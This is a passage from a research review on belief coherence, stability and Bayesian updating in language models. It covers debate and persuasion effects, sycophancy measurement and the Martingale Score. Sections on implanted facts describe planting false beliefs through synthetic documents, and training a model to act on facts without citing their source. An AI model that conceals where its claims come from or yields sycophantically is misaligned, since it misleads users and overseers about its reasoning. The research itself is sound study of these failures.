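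Li and colleagues also elicited probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B in two ways. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but the model's token probabilities added up to 0.74 on average and its verbalized probabilities to 1.05. Since the total changed with the method, at least some of the incoherence comes from the elicitation.

Researchers can isolate the effect of wording by changing only how a prompt describes the same facts. Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) did this in *Same Place, Different Answer* with population estimates, which must add up just as probabilities do. The US census divides areas called tracts into block groups, but some tracts contain only one block group, so the two are the same place. In 60 such cases, three GPT models gave estimates that were typically 17% to 29% lower when the prompt called the place a block group rather than a tract, even after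 the researchers averaged three runs.

Some of this may be sensible guessing, because block groups are usually smaller than tracts and the prompts didn't mention that the tract contained only one block group. In a related test, Shah and colleagues fitted simple statistical formulas to census data, using information like that in the prompts. The gap between the formulas' tract estimates and the sum of their block-group estimates was about as large as it was for the best models. So an estimator that doesn't know the true figures can give answers that are each reasonable but don't fit together.

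Potash separated unstable answers from lasting inconsistency by asking each question in three wordings. If the gap between a model's direct answer and its rebuilt one is +0.4, −0.3 and −0.1 across the wordings, it averages to zero, but gaps of +0.4, +0.3 and +0.2 leave an average inconsistency of +0.3. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had gaps of equal average size, but averaging across wordings removed most of GLM's and left a good part of Gemini's. Potash gave each wording only once, so the test can't distinguish the effect of wording from random variation. That would require several runs of each wording.

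Even if an inconsistency survives all this, the model could still have a single coherent distribution, with its answers all distorted in the same way, as Zhu and Griffiths proposed. Jev's answers fit this idea fairly well. It gave single labels too much probability, so its three separate answers added up to 1.14 on average, and a simple correction would remove much of the excess. In Potash's results, the lasting inconsistencies mostly differed in size and direction between cases, so no fixed correction would remove them. That is better evidence against a single distribution, though it comes from only 57 cases.

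When GPT-OSS-120B gave all 14 probabilities in one response, its incoherence fell to about the level that rounding would produce. So a single instance can write down a coherent distribution even though separate instances don't share one. But it may do so just by making the numbers add up. When Shah and colleagues asked for estimates of a tract and its block groups together, the models chose a total and divided it, often in proportion to land area. The parts added up almost perfectly, but they were no more accurate than an even split of the total. By contrast, adding up separate block-group estimates gave more accurate tract totals than averaging 12 estimates of the tract itself.

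## Whether beliefs persist through rewording, argument and long contexts

Stability is the degree to which a belief persists when the wording, the context or the pressure changes. A model's credences could fit together perfectly at the start of a conversation and still be quite different by the end. Suppose a chatbot says that vitamin C doesn't prevent colds. An experimenter could test the stability of this belief by repeating or rewording the question, arguing for the opposite view, or giving the chatbot a long book to read before asking again. The experimenter could also check how well the belief fits with the chatbot's other beliefs, since a belief that conflicts with them may be easier to dislodge. A model can do well on some of these tests and badly on others.

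### Repeats and rewordings

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that test the same skill, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would make no mistakes if it answered all four questions in a group four times each. The same five models would do this 85.8% of the time on average.

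Some of the drop is inevitable, because 16 tries give a model more chances to fail. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time, so if its errors had been random, it would have got all 16 answers right in 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, of the groups. It actually did so in 92.4%, so its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions that it got right only sometimes. Only the inconsistent answers are clear evidence of instability, because a model that miscounts the same mugs six times may have a stable false belief.

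The exam is a better test of skill than of belief. The questions in a group can have different answers, so a model doesn't need to hold on to any one belief to pass. Mistakes in reading images account for 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had answered wrongly, so failures would probably be rarer on ordinary questions.

Models often answer questions about values more consistently than people do. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares answers to different wordings of the same question. People gave consistent answers about 85% of the time, Scout (one of the nine models) about 90% of the time, and the other eight models every time. But Scout also contradicted itself on opposing personality statements about 21% of the time, more often than people did, even though it repeated its answers to identical questions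 about 93% of the time. Repeating answers does not by itself show a stable view, because a model that agreed with every statement would also repeat itself perfectly.

### Debate, persuasion and random flips

Argument has much larger effects. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question before and after ten rounds of discussion with another model that took the opposite side. In the debates, both models tried to convince each other, while in the persuasion tests only one did, using a set technique such as presenting facts, appealing to values or citing respected people. In two other tasks, models read a long text or did research on the web. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

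| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |

None of the questions was about a settled fact. The debates and persuasion tests used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, and the reading and research tasks used 51 political questions. In one dilemma, a group of artists wants to stage a loud performance in a public square but lacks two of the permits. Geng and colleagues also picked dilemmas and requests on which models disagreed, and these are likely to be close calls. A model such as GPT-5 may change its answer to a dilemma like this without being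 any more likely to change its answer about a settled fact, such as the capital of France. Claude Sonnet 4 seems firmer partly because it often refused the risky requests and kept refusing.

Geng and colleagues don't report a control in which they ask a model the same question twice with nothing in between. Some answers would change even then. If a model gives one of two answers with probability *p* each time, independently, then

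chance that two answers differ = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

This is 18% when *p* is 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 50% when *p* is 0.5. When *p* is near 0.5, random flips could therefore explain much of the change in the less persuadable models, and most of GPT-5's 54.7% after debate. They can't explain the 72.7% after persuasion with facts, which is above the maximum, so the persuasion must have changed GPT-5's probabilities.

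GPT-5 also rated its agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, and its ratings moved an average of 29 points away from its original side after both kinds of conversation. Random variation could produce a little of this movement, since an unusually extreme first answer tends to be followed by a milder one, but 29 points is a large shift, so the debates probably also had a real effect.

Some models flip their answers at random more often than others. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asked eight models whether particular arguments would persuade them and ran the experiment three times. Any two of GPT-5.5's runs agreed in at least 92.8% of cases, while all three of MiniMax-M2.5's runs agreed in only 58.5%. Researchers studying persuasion need to measure this variation for their own models and questions before they attribute a changed answer to an argument.

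Some models also give up factual answers under persuasion. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief?*, tried to talk six models out of their answers on general knowledge, medicine and social bias. In Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, 82.5% of the changes came after just one persuasive message. Models gave way sooner when they had to state their confidence, though Huang and colleagues had expected them to hold out longer.

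A model's initial confidence in an answer gives some indication of whether it will keep that answer. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were initially more confident in the answers they kept to the end than in those they later abandoned, while Qwen 2.5 7B was initially less confident in the answers it kept. *Who Flips?* (2026) reports that models were more likely to change their initial answers after a counterargument when those answers contained more hedging. In the same study, models were, if anything, more likely to keep their answers when the counterargument was more confident.

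### Political texts and longer contexts

A model's answers can also change when nobody is trying to persuade it. In the reading task, Geng and colleagues gave models up to 80,000 words of one of 14 political texts and asked for a summary. They then repeated the 51 political questions. Grok 4 changed 51% of its answers after reading Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*, but only 15.7% after John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Geng and colleagues attribute the larger effect of conservative texts to the models' progressive starting positions, which left more room to move the other way. The answers generally moved in the direction of the text, so the changes were not just random.

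To find out which parts of a text were responsible, Geng and colleagues removed the 200 sentences most closely related to each question. With conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers to a set of ten questions, the same as with the full text. They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than specific information on the topic. Yet Grok 4 still changed 76.7% of its answers when it read only the ten most relevant sentences, so either the framing or a few pointed sentences may be enough to change its answers.

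Research had a weaker effect, perhaps because the research agents kept short excerpts and summaries in their contexts instead of whole books. After five of the 14 research tasks, GPT-5 gave the same answers to all 51 questions as before. This result is the closest the study has to the missing control, and it suggests that GPT-5's answers to political questions rarely change at random. The 13.5% that changed after reading were therefore probably real changes.

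The researchers also gave the models tasks in which an action implied a political view, such as approving or denying a traveller's entry at a border checkpoint. After research, 9.9% of GPT-5's actions changed, compared with 1.7% of its answers. The research may have influenced its actions without changing its stated opinions, or its actions may vary more from run to run. Repeating the tasks without the research would distinguish these explanations.

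A model's context also grows as it writes out its reasoning, and a reader can follow that reasoning only if the model's beliefs develop consistently with it. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs agree before and after its context gets longer. Because a model that can't solve an ordinary quiz question may change its answer by guessing, they wrote multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so that a model could be consistent whichever one it chose. Larger size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency, although the models trained this way also made more logical errors.

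### The guessing game

Sometimes a model has to remember something it hasn't written down. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a version of Twenty Questions. One model saw a list of ten numbers or ten things, secretly picked one, and answered yes-or-no questions from a second model. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the first model, in the copy, which item it had picked. This question never appeared in the original game, so it couldn't affect later answers.

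A model can change its choice in this game without contradicting itself. In one example, it starts with an Arctic bear and later names a panda, and all its answers are true of both animals. The drift rate is the number of such changes divided by the number of turns. GPT-4o had a drift rate of 43% with numbers and 23% with things. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a drift rate of 12% with things, but with numbers it named a different number every time. Almost every game included at least one change. The researchers set the temperature to zero for the standard versions of the models, so random sampling doesn't explain their drift. The models kept to their choice when it was written in the context.

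The simplest explanation is that the models often hadn't picked anything. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.1 said it was thinking of a five-letter word. When the user paused the game and asked it to be honest, it replied that it had no stored word and had been role-playing. A model's account of its own workings is weak evidence, and in principle a model could hold an unstated choice in its activations, as Claude seems to have done with its planned rhyme. But Luo and colleagues' results suggest that the models they tested couldn't do this reliably.

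A reasoning model could write its choice in its reasoning, but this helps only if the reasoning stays in the context on later turns. In the experiments, reasoning had mixed effects. DeepSeek-V3.1's drift rate rose from 38% to 54% with numbers but fell from 38% to 27% with things. Luo and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model with a penalty for departing from its first choice. The model's drift rate fell from 37% to 14%, but its choice still changed at least once in nearly every game.

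These results don't show that a model's factual beliefs drift in the same way. The weights contain information about the capital of Australia, and the model can draw on it in every conversation, but they contain nothing about which animal the model picked in this particular game.

### Graded belief stability

A model might have the same credence in "Paris is in France" as in "Oslo is in Norway" but not have ruled out "Oslo is in Sweden". Its belief about Oslo would then be less stable, because it conflicts with another claim the model still considers possible. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) turned this idea into a measure in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*.

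They started from a theory of the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb. On a simple view, believing a claim means having a credence in it above some threshold. Leitgeb's Humean thesis adds that the credence must stay above the threshold on the supposition of any other claim that the believer doesn't reject. This is an all-or-nothing condition, so a single troublesome claim can disqualify a belief. Dies and colleagues replace it with a score between 0 and 1:

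stability of *P* = (number of claims *x* for which the credence in *P* given *x* is above the threshold) / (number of claims *x*)

Here *x* ranges over all the claims, apart from *P* itself, that the model believes or is undecided about. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the model has a credence of 0.70 in both the Oslo claim and the Paris claim. With invented figures, the calculation might look like this:

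| Supposition | Credence in "Oslo is in Norway" | Credence in "Paris is in France" |
|---|---|---|
| Surat is in India | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Oslo is in Sweden | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| The other claim in the heading | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| **Stability** | **3/4 = 0.75** | **4/4 = 1** |

Norminsk and Jamoates are made-up names, so the model should be undecided about that claim. Dies and colleagues used Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three-class probe to identify beliefs. A model counts as rejecting a claim only if the probe classifies the claim as false. To estimate the credence in *P* given *x*, they trained a second probe of the same kind on sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*." They set the threshold at the lowest probability of "true" that the first probe gave to any statement it classified as true.

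The study measured the stability of beliefs in 12 open models with roughly 3 to 73 billion weights, using statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. Larger models weren't consistently more stable. In the typical model, a belief's probability alone accounted for less than half of the variation in stability. Beliefs that were unusually stable or fragile for their probability in one model tended to be so in others, though the correlations were modest, with medians between 0.23 and 0.31. Some of this agreement may come from testing the models with the same statements and type of probe.

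The scores are hard to interpret because most of the claims used as suppositions have nothing to do with the belief being tested. Supposing that Surat is in India shouldn't affect anyone's view of where Oslo is, yet a score of 0.88 means that 12% of the suppositions dislodged the average belief about a city. The score may therefore reflect how easily irrelevant text disturbs the probe's reading, as well as how the model's beliefs affect each other. Dies and colleagues give every claim equal weight and acknowledge that a different weighting would define a different kind of stability.

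They also tested whether the score is related to behaviour. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and then challenged its answer three times. Movement is the average size of the change in the probability of the model's original answer with each challenge. If that probability goes from 0.9 to 0.7, then to 0.8 and then to 0.6, the movement is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.17.

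The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the differences were small, with medians of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicines and 0.022 for words. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations, and entirely below zero in one. The link probably exists, since the direction was so consistent, but it is too weak to predict how a particular model will react to a challenge. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so this study can't show whether the link is stronger in newer ones.

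### Implanted facts

Researchers can also implant a new belief in a model and test how firmly it holds. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, mostly one at a time, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods. The first was to state the claim in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 prompts that another model had written. The second was to edit the weights directly, with an algorithm that replaces one stored association with another. The third, called synthetic document finetuning, was to train the model on 40,000 documents that other language models had written as if the claim were true, such as news articles and textbook passages, together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

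A real belief should influence more than direct answers, so Slocum and colleagues first tested whether models used the false claim in other tasks. They had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast ovens wear out. Models that had received the claim through a prompt or documents generally used it in all these tasks. Direct edits to the weights worked poorly, often changing one consequence of the claim without producing a consistent set of beliefs.

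To test robustness, the researchers told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 spent four turns pointing out contradictions. Beliefs instilled through prompts or direct edits often collapsed, while most of those instilled through training on documents survived. Some of the document-trained models tried to convince Claude that it was wrong. Asking a model to reason for longer made almost no difference, at least in Qwen3 32B and up to about 1,200 tokens.

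Document training was much less successful with egregious falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. After training, a model used the false law to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticize a text. The belief depended on the kind of question, which is the sort of instability the rewording tests are meant to detect. One explanation is that the false law conflicts with the rest of what the model learned about gravity, whereas little else in its training depends on the temperature of an oven.

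Finally, Slocum and colleagues used probes to compare the activations for implanted claims with those for known truths. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the false claims as true, except for the egregious ones, whether the claims came from documents or a prompt. In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes to tell them apart, testing each probe on a claim left out of its training. These probes still identified most of the implanted falsehoods, missing only the most plausible ones, which were mainly about recent events.

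That result may reflect the style of the synthetic documents rather than the model secretly disbelieving the rest. The documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have picked up traces of this. Including true implanted claims helps rule out that the probe was only detecting artificial training, but it could still have been detecting differences between documents about true claims and documents about false ones.

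Document training normally requires a new model for each claim or set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe whatever appeared in a special field of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents covering up to 10,000 false facts, placing the relevant fact in the field before each document, and then tested it on facts it had never seen. Their belief rate is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the field or the prompt. On simple questions, this rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

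Part of this increase comes from a change in how the model talks about the fact. The original model sometimes acted on a fact in the field, but it nearly always mentioned where the fact came from, which counts as a failure. In one smaller test, it acted on the fact in 30% of its responses, but only 8% of its responses did so without citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger added a second stage of training that rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning its source. They warn that this could teach the model to omit the source without strengthening its belief in the fact.

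For independent evidence, Sutradhar and Roger translated activations from the middle of the network into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These words came up often when the original model processed a false fact, but in the trained model they came up hardly more often for a false fact than for a true one. The trained model's belief was still fragile. When a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources stated the opposite, it abandoned the belief more often than a model trained on documents about that one fact. When testing training settings, Sutradhar and Roger also chose one that left the model's beliefs unchanged when the field was empty, so the false belief, if it is one, belongs to an instance rather than to the weights.

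### When persistence is a virtue

Whether a belief should persist depends on what the model has learned since it last stated it. Repeating a question, or rewording it without changing its meaning, provides no evidence about the answer, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the model's credence should stay the same. An objection without an argument provides almost no evidence, unless the user is likely to know better. In these cases, changing the belief is a fault even if the new answer happens to be better. But the model should revise its belief when new information counts against it, just as a doctor should reconsider a diagnosis of pneumonia after a clear scan and a negative test.

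Changes of mind after persuasion with facts are therefore harder to judge than changes after a mere objection. GPT-5 may have heard considerations about a moral dilemma that it hadn't thought of, and it would be stubborn to ignore them. But the other model had instructions to argue against whichever side GPT-5 took. An advocate presents only the evidence that suits their case, and a careful listener allows for this. If GPT-5 can be talked out of either answer to the same dilemma, its final opinion mostly depends on which side the other model argued. We can't tell from Geng and colleagues' results how often this happens. To find out, they would need to start the model from each side of the same question and see whether good arguments lead it to the same conclusion.

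Training a model to resist persuasion can protect it from misleading arguments, but the model would be worse than before if it resisted sound corrections just as firmly. Huang and colleagues raised GPT-4o-mini's resistance to 98.6% by training it against persuasive attacks. The same training left Llama models with resistance below 14%, so it isn't dependable.

Stubbornness is harder to distinguish from a reasonable response to evidence in models with implanted beliefs. A model that defends a baking temperature of 450°F against Claude's correct objections has seen 40,000 documents that agree with it, and Claude is one dissenting voice. A person who had read only those documents might reasonably react the same way. But when the researchers tell the model that its recent training contained a falsehood, they give it a reason to doubt the documents themselves, so a model that responded to evidence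 should become much less confident. Most of the implanted beliefs hardly weakened, which is stronger evidence of stubbornness than anything in the debates.

A good believer gives up false beliefs more readily than true ones. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports the reverse in two models with about one billion weights. When a user pushed back, the models replaced a right answer with a wrong one 42% and 43% of the time, but replaced a wrong answer with the right one only 12.5% and 14% of the time. At rates of 42% and 12.5%, a model that began with 80 right answers out of 100 would lose about 34 and gain 2 or 3. Random changes would produce part of this difference in rates, because a question usually has more wrong answers than right ones. Even so, both models would have been more accurate if they had kept their original answers.

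## Whether models update correctly on evidence

A model that changes its mind when it should can still change it by the wrong amount. Bayes' rule calculates the right amount from a prior (the credence before the evidence) and likelihoods (the probabilities of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false). Researchers can test a model's posterior, its credence after the evidence, in two ways, and a model can pass either test and fail the other. They can take the prior and likelihoods from the model and test whether the posterior is consistent with them, or take them from the facts and test whether the posterior is correct.

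### Consistent updates and correct updates

The earlier patient had a 30% chance of kidney disease before testing positive on a test with a likelihood ratio of 4, so the correct posterior is 63%. Suppose two models know how good the test is but start with a credence of only 10%. Bayes' rule takes their odds from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a credence of 31%. If the first model answers 31%, it has updated consistently but is wrong by 32 percentage points because its prior was wrong. The second model answers 63%, which is right but doesn't follow from its own prior and likelihoods.

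Researchers can check whether a model's posteriors match the ones implied by its own priors and likelihoods, even on moral questions and unresolved forecasts, but a model can pass this check just by being certain. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) applies the check to GPT-4o and Claude. In one of its tests, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite, meaning the model assigned zero probability to the evidence if the claim was false. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior of 100% for any prior above zero, so the model only has to report 100% to be consistent.

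### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested the consistency of base models using token probabilities. In one example, the text is "My favourite author is", and the probabilities of "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the next words give the prior odds between the two. The experimenters add "I prefer reading social observers" before this text and measure the odds again. In separate instances, they name the author first and measure the probability of the remark about social observers, which gives the likelihoods. They then compare two quantities:

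expected update = log [P(remark given Austen) / P(remark given Shakespeare)]

observed update = log-odds after the remark − log-odds before it

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between how much a model's beliefs change after it reads a remark and how much they should change under Bayes' theorem, given the model's own probabilities. It was calculated across 6,460 combinations of answers, remarks and earlier conversation. The coefficient was positive for every model and rose with size, from 0.48 for a version of GPT-2 with 140 million weights to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion. Its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.91.

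A correlation doesn't show whether the updates are large enough. A model whose log-odds always moved half as far as they should would still have a correlation of 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also report the slope of the observed updates against the expected ones, which should be 1. Every model's slope was below 1, and the Qwen model's was 0.48. At that rate, the positive kidney test would raise a credence of 30% to only 45%.

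The models may update more fully than the slopes suggest. The slopes were lower when the remarks were less probable as text, and Imran and colleagues don't determine why. Random error in the measured likelihoods would also lower the slopes, because it would add noise to the expected updates that the observed updates wouldn't share.

It is also unclear whether the benefit of size extends to chatbots. Atwell and colleagues tested post-trained models that stated their probabilities and found that size had little effect on how far posteriors were from those implied by Bayes' rule. The root-mean-square gap was 0.307 for a Llama model with 1 billion weights, 0.454 for a Mistral model with 7 billion and 0.269 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two measures could also give conflicting results for the same model. Imran and colleagues suggest that a measure based on error size may penalize models with more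 confident predictions.

### The diabetes experiment and the information processing gap

Pal and colleagues applied both standards to the same cases, using medical records from a well-known diabetes dataset. They randomly divided each patient's measurements, such as age, weight and blood glucose, into two groups. A model saw the first group and answered "T" or "F" to whether the patient would be classified as diabetic. The token probabilities gave its prior. It then saw the second group and answered again, which gave its posterior. The researchers also elicited the likelihoods and calculated the posterior implied by Bayes' rule.

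The mean squared gap between the elicited and calculated posteriors was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent of the seven models, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. Taking square roots gives typical gaps of about 24 percentage points for Llama and up to 50 for the worst model. When compared with the actual diagnoses, the elicited posterior was less accurate than the prior for every model except GPT-4o, so the other models' predictions would have been better without the second group of measurements. The calculated posterior was also more accurate than the elicited one.

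The models had little chance to do well in this experiment. They had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning, because they often refused to state a probability. The second question also came after the model's own answer to the first, which may have influenced its second answer.

*AutoDiscovery* (2025), which describes a system for automated research, gives a smaller example of the same problem. GPT-4o had a credence of 0.96 in the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After it was given experimental evidence, its credence fell to 0.51, as if it had started without a prior. Combining the prior with the evidence by formula gave 0.74.

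Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* that predictions can get worse when a program does the updating with numbers supplied by the model, which is the approach the results above suggest. They treat a language model as an information processing rule, which takes in a prior and some evidence and returns a posterior. Arnold Zellner proved in 1988 that Bayes' rule is the optimal such rule, because its posterior contains exactly the information that went in. The information processing gap measures how far an update departs from this ideal. Chen and colleagues tried several ways for models to take in evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates. Others seemed to follow a learned heuristic, and these updates often led to better task performance than exact Bayesian ones.

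This is possible because exact updating gives the best predictions only if the likelihoods are right. Suppose a laboratory runs the kidney test twice on the same blood sample, and the second result always agrees with the first. A second positive result adds no information, so the correct posterior is still 63%. A model that treats the results as independent has a misspecified model of the world. If it applies Bayes' rule exactly, it multiplies the odds by 4 twice, from 3/7 to 48/7, and ends up at 87%. If it uses a heuristic that only doubles the odds each time, it ends up at 12/7, or 63%, because the heuristic's underreaction cancels the model's error about the test. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that the models' probabilistic models of the world are misspecified.

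*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) builds this kind of caution into the formula, an approach called tempering:

log-odds after = log-odds before + α × log likelihood ratio

Setting α below 1 gives each piece of evidence less weight. In the repeated-test example, α = 0.5 turns each likelihood ratio of 4 into 2. But α = 0.5 would underweight two independent tests, so whoever sets α needs to know how much the evidence overlaps.

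A gap between the posterior elicited from a model and the one Bayes' rule implies doesn't show which is less accurate. The elicited posterior was usually less accurate in the diabetes experiment, but more accurate in many of Chen and colleagues' tests.

### The Martingale Score

Updating can also be checked without likelihoods, using the martingale property. This property requires the expected later credence, given the present one, to equal the present one, so someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. For example, if the kidney patient's test hasn't come back yet, there is a 38% chance that it will be positive and raise the credence to 63.2%, and a 62% chance that it will be negative and lower it to 9.7%. The average of the two possible credences, weighted by their chances, is 0.38 × 63.2% + 0.62 × 9.7% = 30%, which is the credence before the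 test.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a regression over many questions:

change in credence = β₀ + β₁ × prior + error

The score is the slope β₁, which equals the covariance between the prior and the change divided by the variance of the prior. If the average change is zero at every prior, the covariance and the slope are both zero. A positive slope means high credences tend to rise relative to low ones. He et al. call this entrenchment, because the model moves towards whatever it already favoured.

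The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. GPT-4o scored the credence expressed in each step of a model's written reasoning. When the models reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall.

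Noise in the measured prior can't explain these positive slopes. Suppose the judge scores a prior slightly too high by accident. The model then seems to start higher than it did, and its later credence seems to have fallen. Random errors therefore make high priors look as if they fall and low ones as if they rise. If the errors are independent of each other and of the credences, then

measured slope = (β₁*V* − *N*) / (*V* + *N*)

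where *V* is the variance of the true priors and *N* is the variance of the noise. If the true priors have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the noise has one of 0.05, a perfect Bayesian would have a measured slope of about −0.06, and a true slope of 0.10 would appear as 0.035. Correcting for such noise would make the entrenchment look worse.

A positive slope can still arise without a bias towards existing opinions. A model may write cautiously at first, so that the judge scores a credence of 80% as 65% and a credence of 20% as 35%. If the model later states its view plainly, the scores move towards 80% and 20% even though its credence hasn't changed.

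A perfect Bayesian can also have a positive slope if its priors are too close to 50%. Suppose it gives some patients a 30% chance of disease when only 10% of them are ill, and others a 70% chance when 90% are ill. All of them take the kidney test, and the Bayesian updates correctly on the results. Its average credence falls to about 24% in the first group and rises to about 76% in the second, so the slope is 0.32. The martingale property holds for a reasoner's own expectations, so the regression tests it only if the priors are also right on average.

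In forecasting, the combinations of model and prompt with steeper slopes tended to have worse Brier scores, and those with a slope of about 0.04 did worse than answering 50% every time. If timid priors were the whole explanation, reasoning should have improved the forecasts. The results therefore support He and colleagues' interpretation, although a correlation across models and prompts can't prove that entrenchment caused the errors. The models were also mostly reasoning about information they already had, so the results provide little evidence about how they respond to new observations.

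*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied the same regression to a task in which models received a series of experimental results, and found overreaction instead. The models seemed to overwrite most of their prior beliefs at the first update. A second measure compared how much the credences moved with how much uncertainty fell. These amounts should be equal on average for a Bayesian, but the comparison indicated too much movement. Noise is a more serious problem for this conclusion, because random errors make the slope more negative and add movement.

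### Answering the same question repeatedly

In 2024, Fabian Falck and colleagues tested whether language models satisfy the martingale property on artificial tasks, such as continuing a series of random numbers. The models violated it, and the researchers concluded that language models do not in general learn from their context in a Bayesian way.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested whether models update correctly on evidence using ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question many times in one context, so that each new answer followed all the earlier ones. A model's own repeated answers provide no evidence about the question. The probability it gives any option can therefore vary within a run, but the average over many runs should be the same at the first answer as at the twentieth. The average instead drifted for about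 five answers and then levelled off. The drift mostly disappeared when the researchers first collected five answers in fresh contexts and put them in the prompt.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the earlier answers summarize the model's uncertainty. Five Cs in the context indicate a settled view, while a mixture of letters indicates doubt. They acknowledge that a flat average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't establish it, since predictable changes in individual runs could cancel out. The probabilities may also settle at a different level from where they began, so a stable answer isn't necessarily the model's original view.

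### Sycophancy and the value of an opinion

A user's opinion can be evidence. If someone who took part in a negotiation expects it to fail, a model should probably lower its credence that it will succeed. Sycophancy is updating on a user's opinion more than its value as evidence justifies. Counting how often a model shifts toward users' opinions overestimates sycophancy, because some of those shifts are reasonable.

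BASIL, a framework by Atwell and colleagues, separates the effect of anyone's opinion from the added effect of the opinion being the user's. A model estimates the probability of an outcome first from the evidence alone, then when the prompt adds that a named person believes the outcome will occur, and then when the user says "I believe" it will. If the three estimates are 50%, 60% and 70%, the log-odds are 0, 0.41 and 0.85. The rise of 0.41 is the effect of anyone's opinion, and the further rise of 0.44 is the added effect of the opinion being the user's.

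The models predicted how conversations would end and judged the morality of actions and what is acceptable in different cultures. When they stated their probabilities once, the extra effect of the user was 1.163 for the smallest Llama model, enough to raise a credence of 50% to 76%. It was only 0.075 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.069 for Claude Haiku 4.5, enough to raise it to about 52%. GPT-4o-mini moved by 0.398 in total, so most of its response would have been mistaken for sycophancy without the comparison.

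The comparison isn't perfect. A user may know more about their own negotiation than an unknown person called Emma does, which would justify some of the extra effect. But a user who mentions only Emma's opinion may be hinting at their own, as Atwell and colleagues note, so the comparison could hide some sycophancy.

BASIL also measures whether a user's opinion moves the model's posterior closer to the one implied by its own prior and likelihoods. The error grew when the opinion pushed a model that had already updated too far even further, and usually shrank when the model had updated too little. Both results follow largely from arithmetic, though a large push can turn an update that was too small into one that is too large. Atwell and colleagues rightly don't count the smaller errors as better reasoning. Their target posterior doesn't treat the user's opinion as evidence, so a model that gave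 the opinion reasonable weight could appear to make an error.

### Long games and corrected evidence

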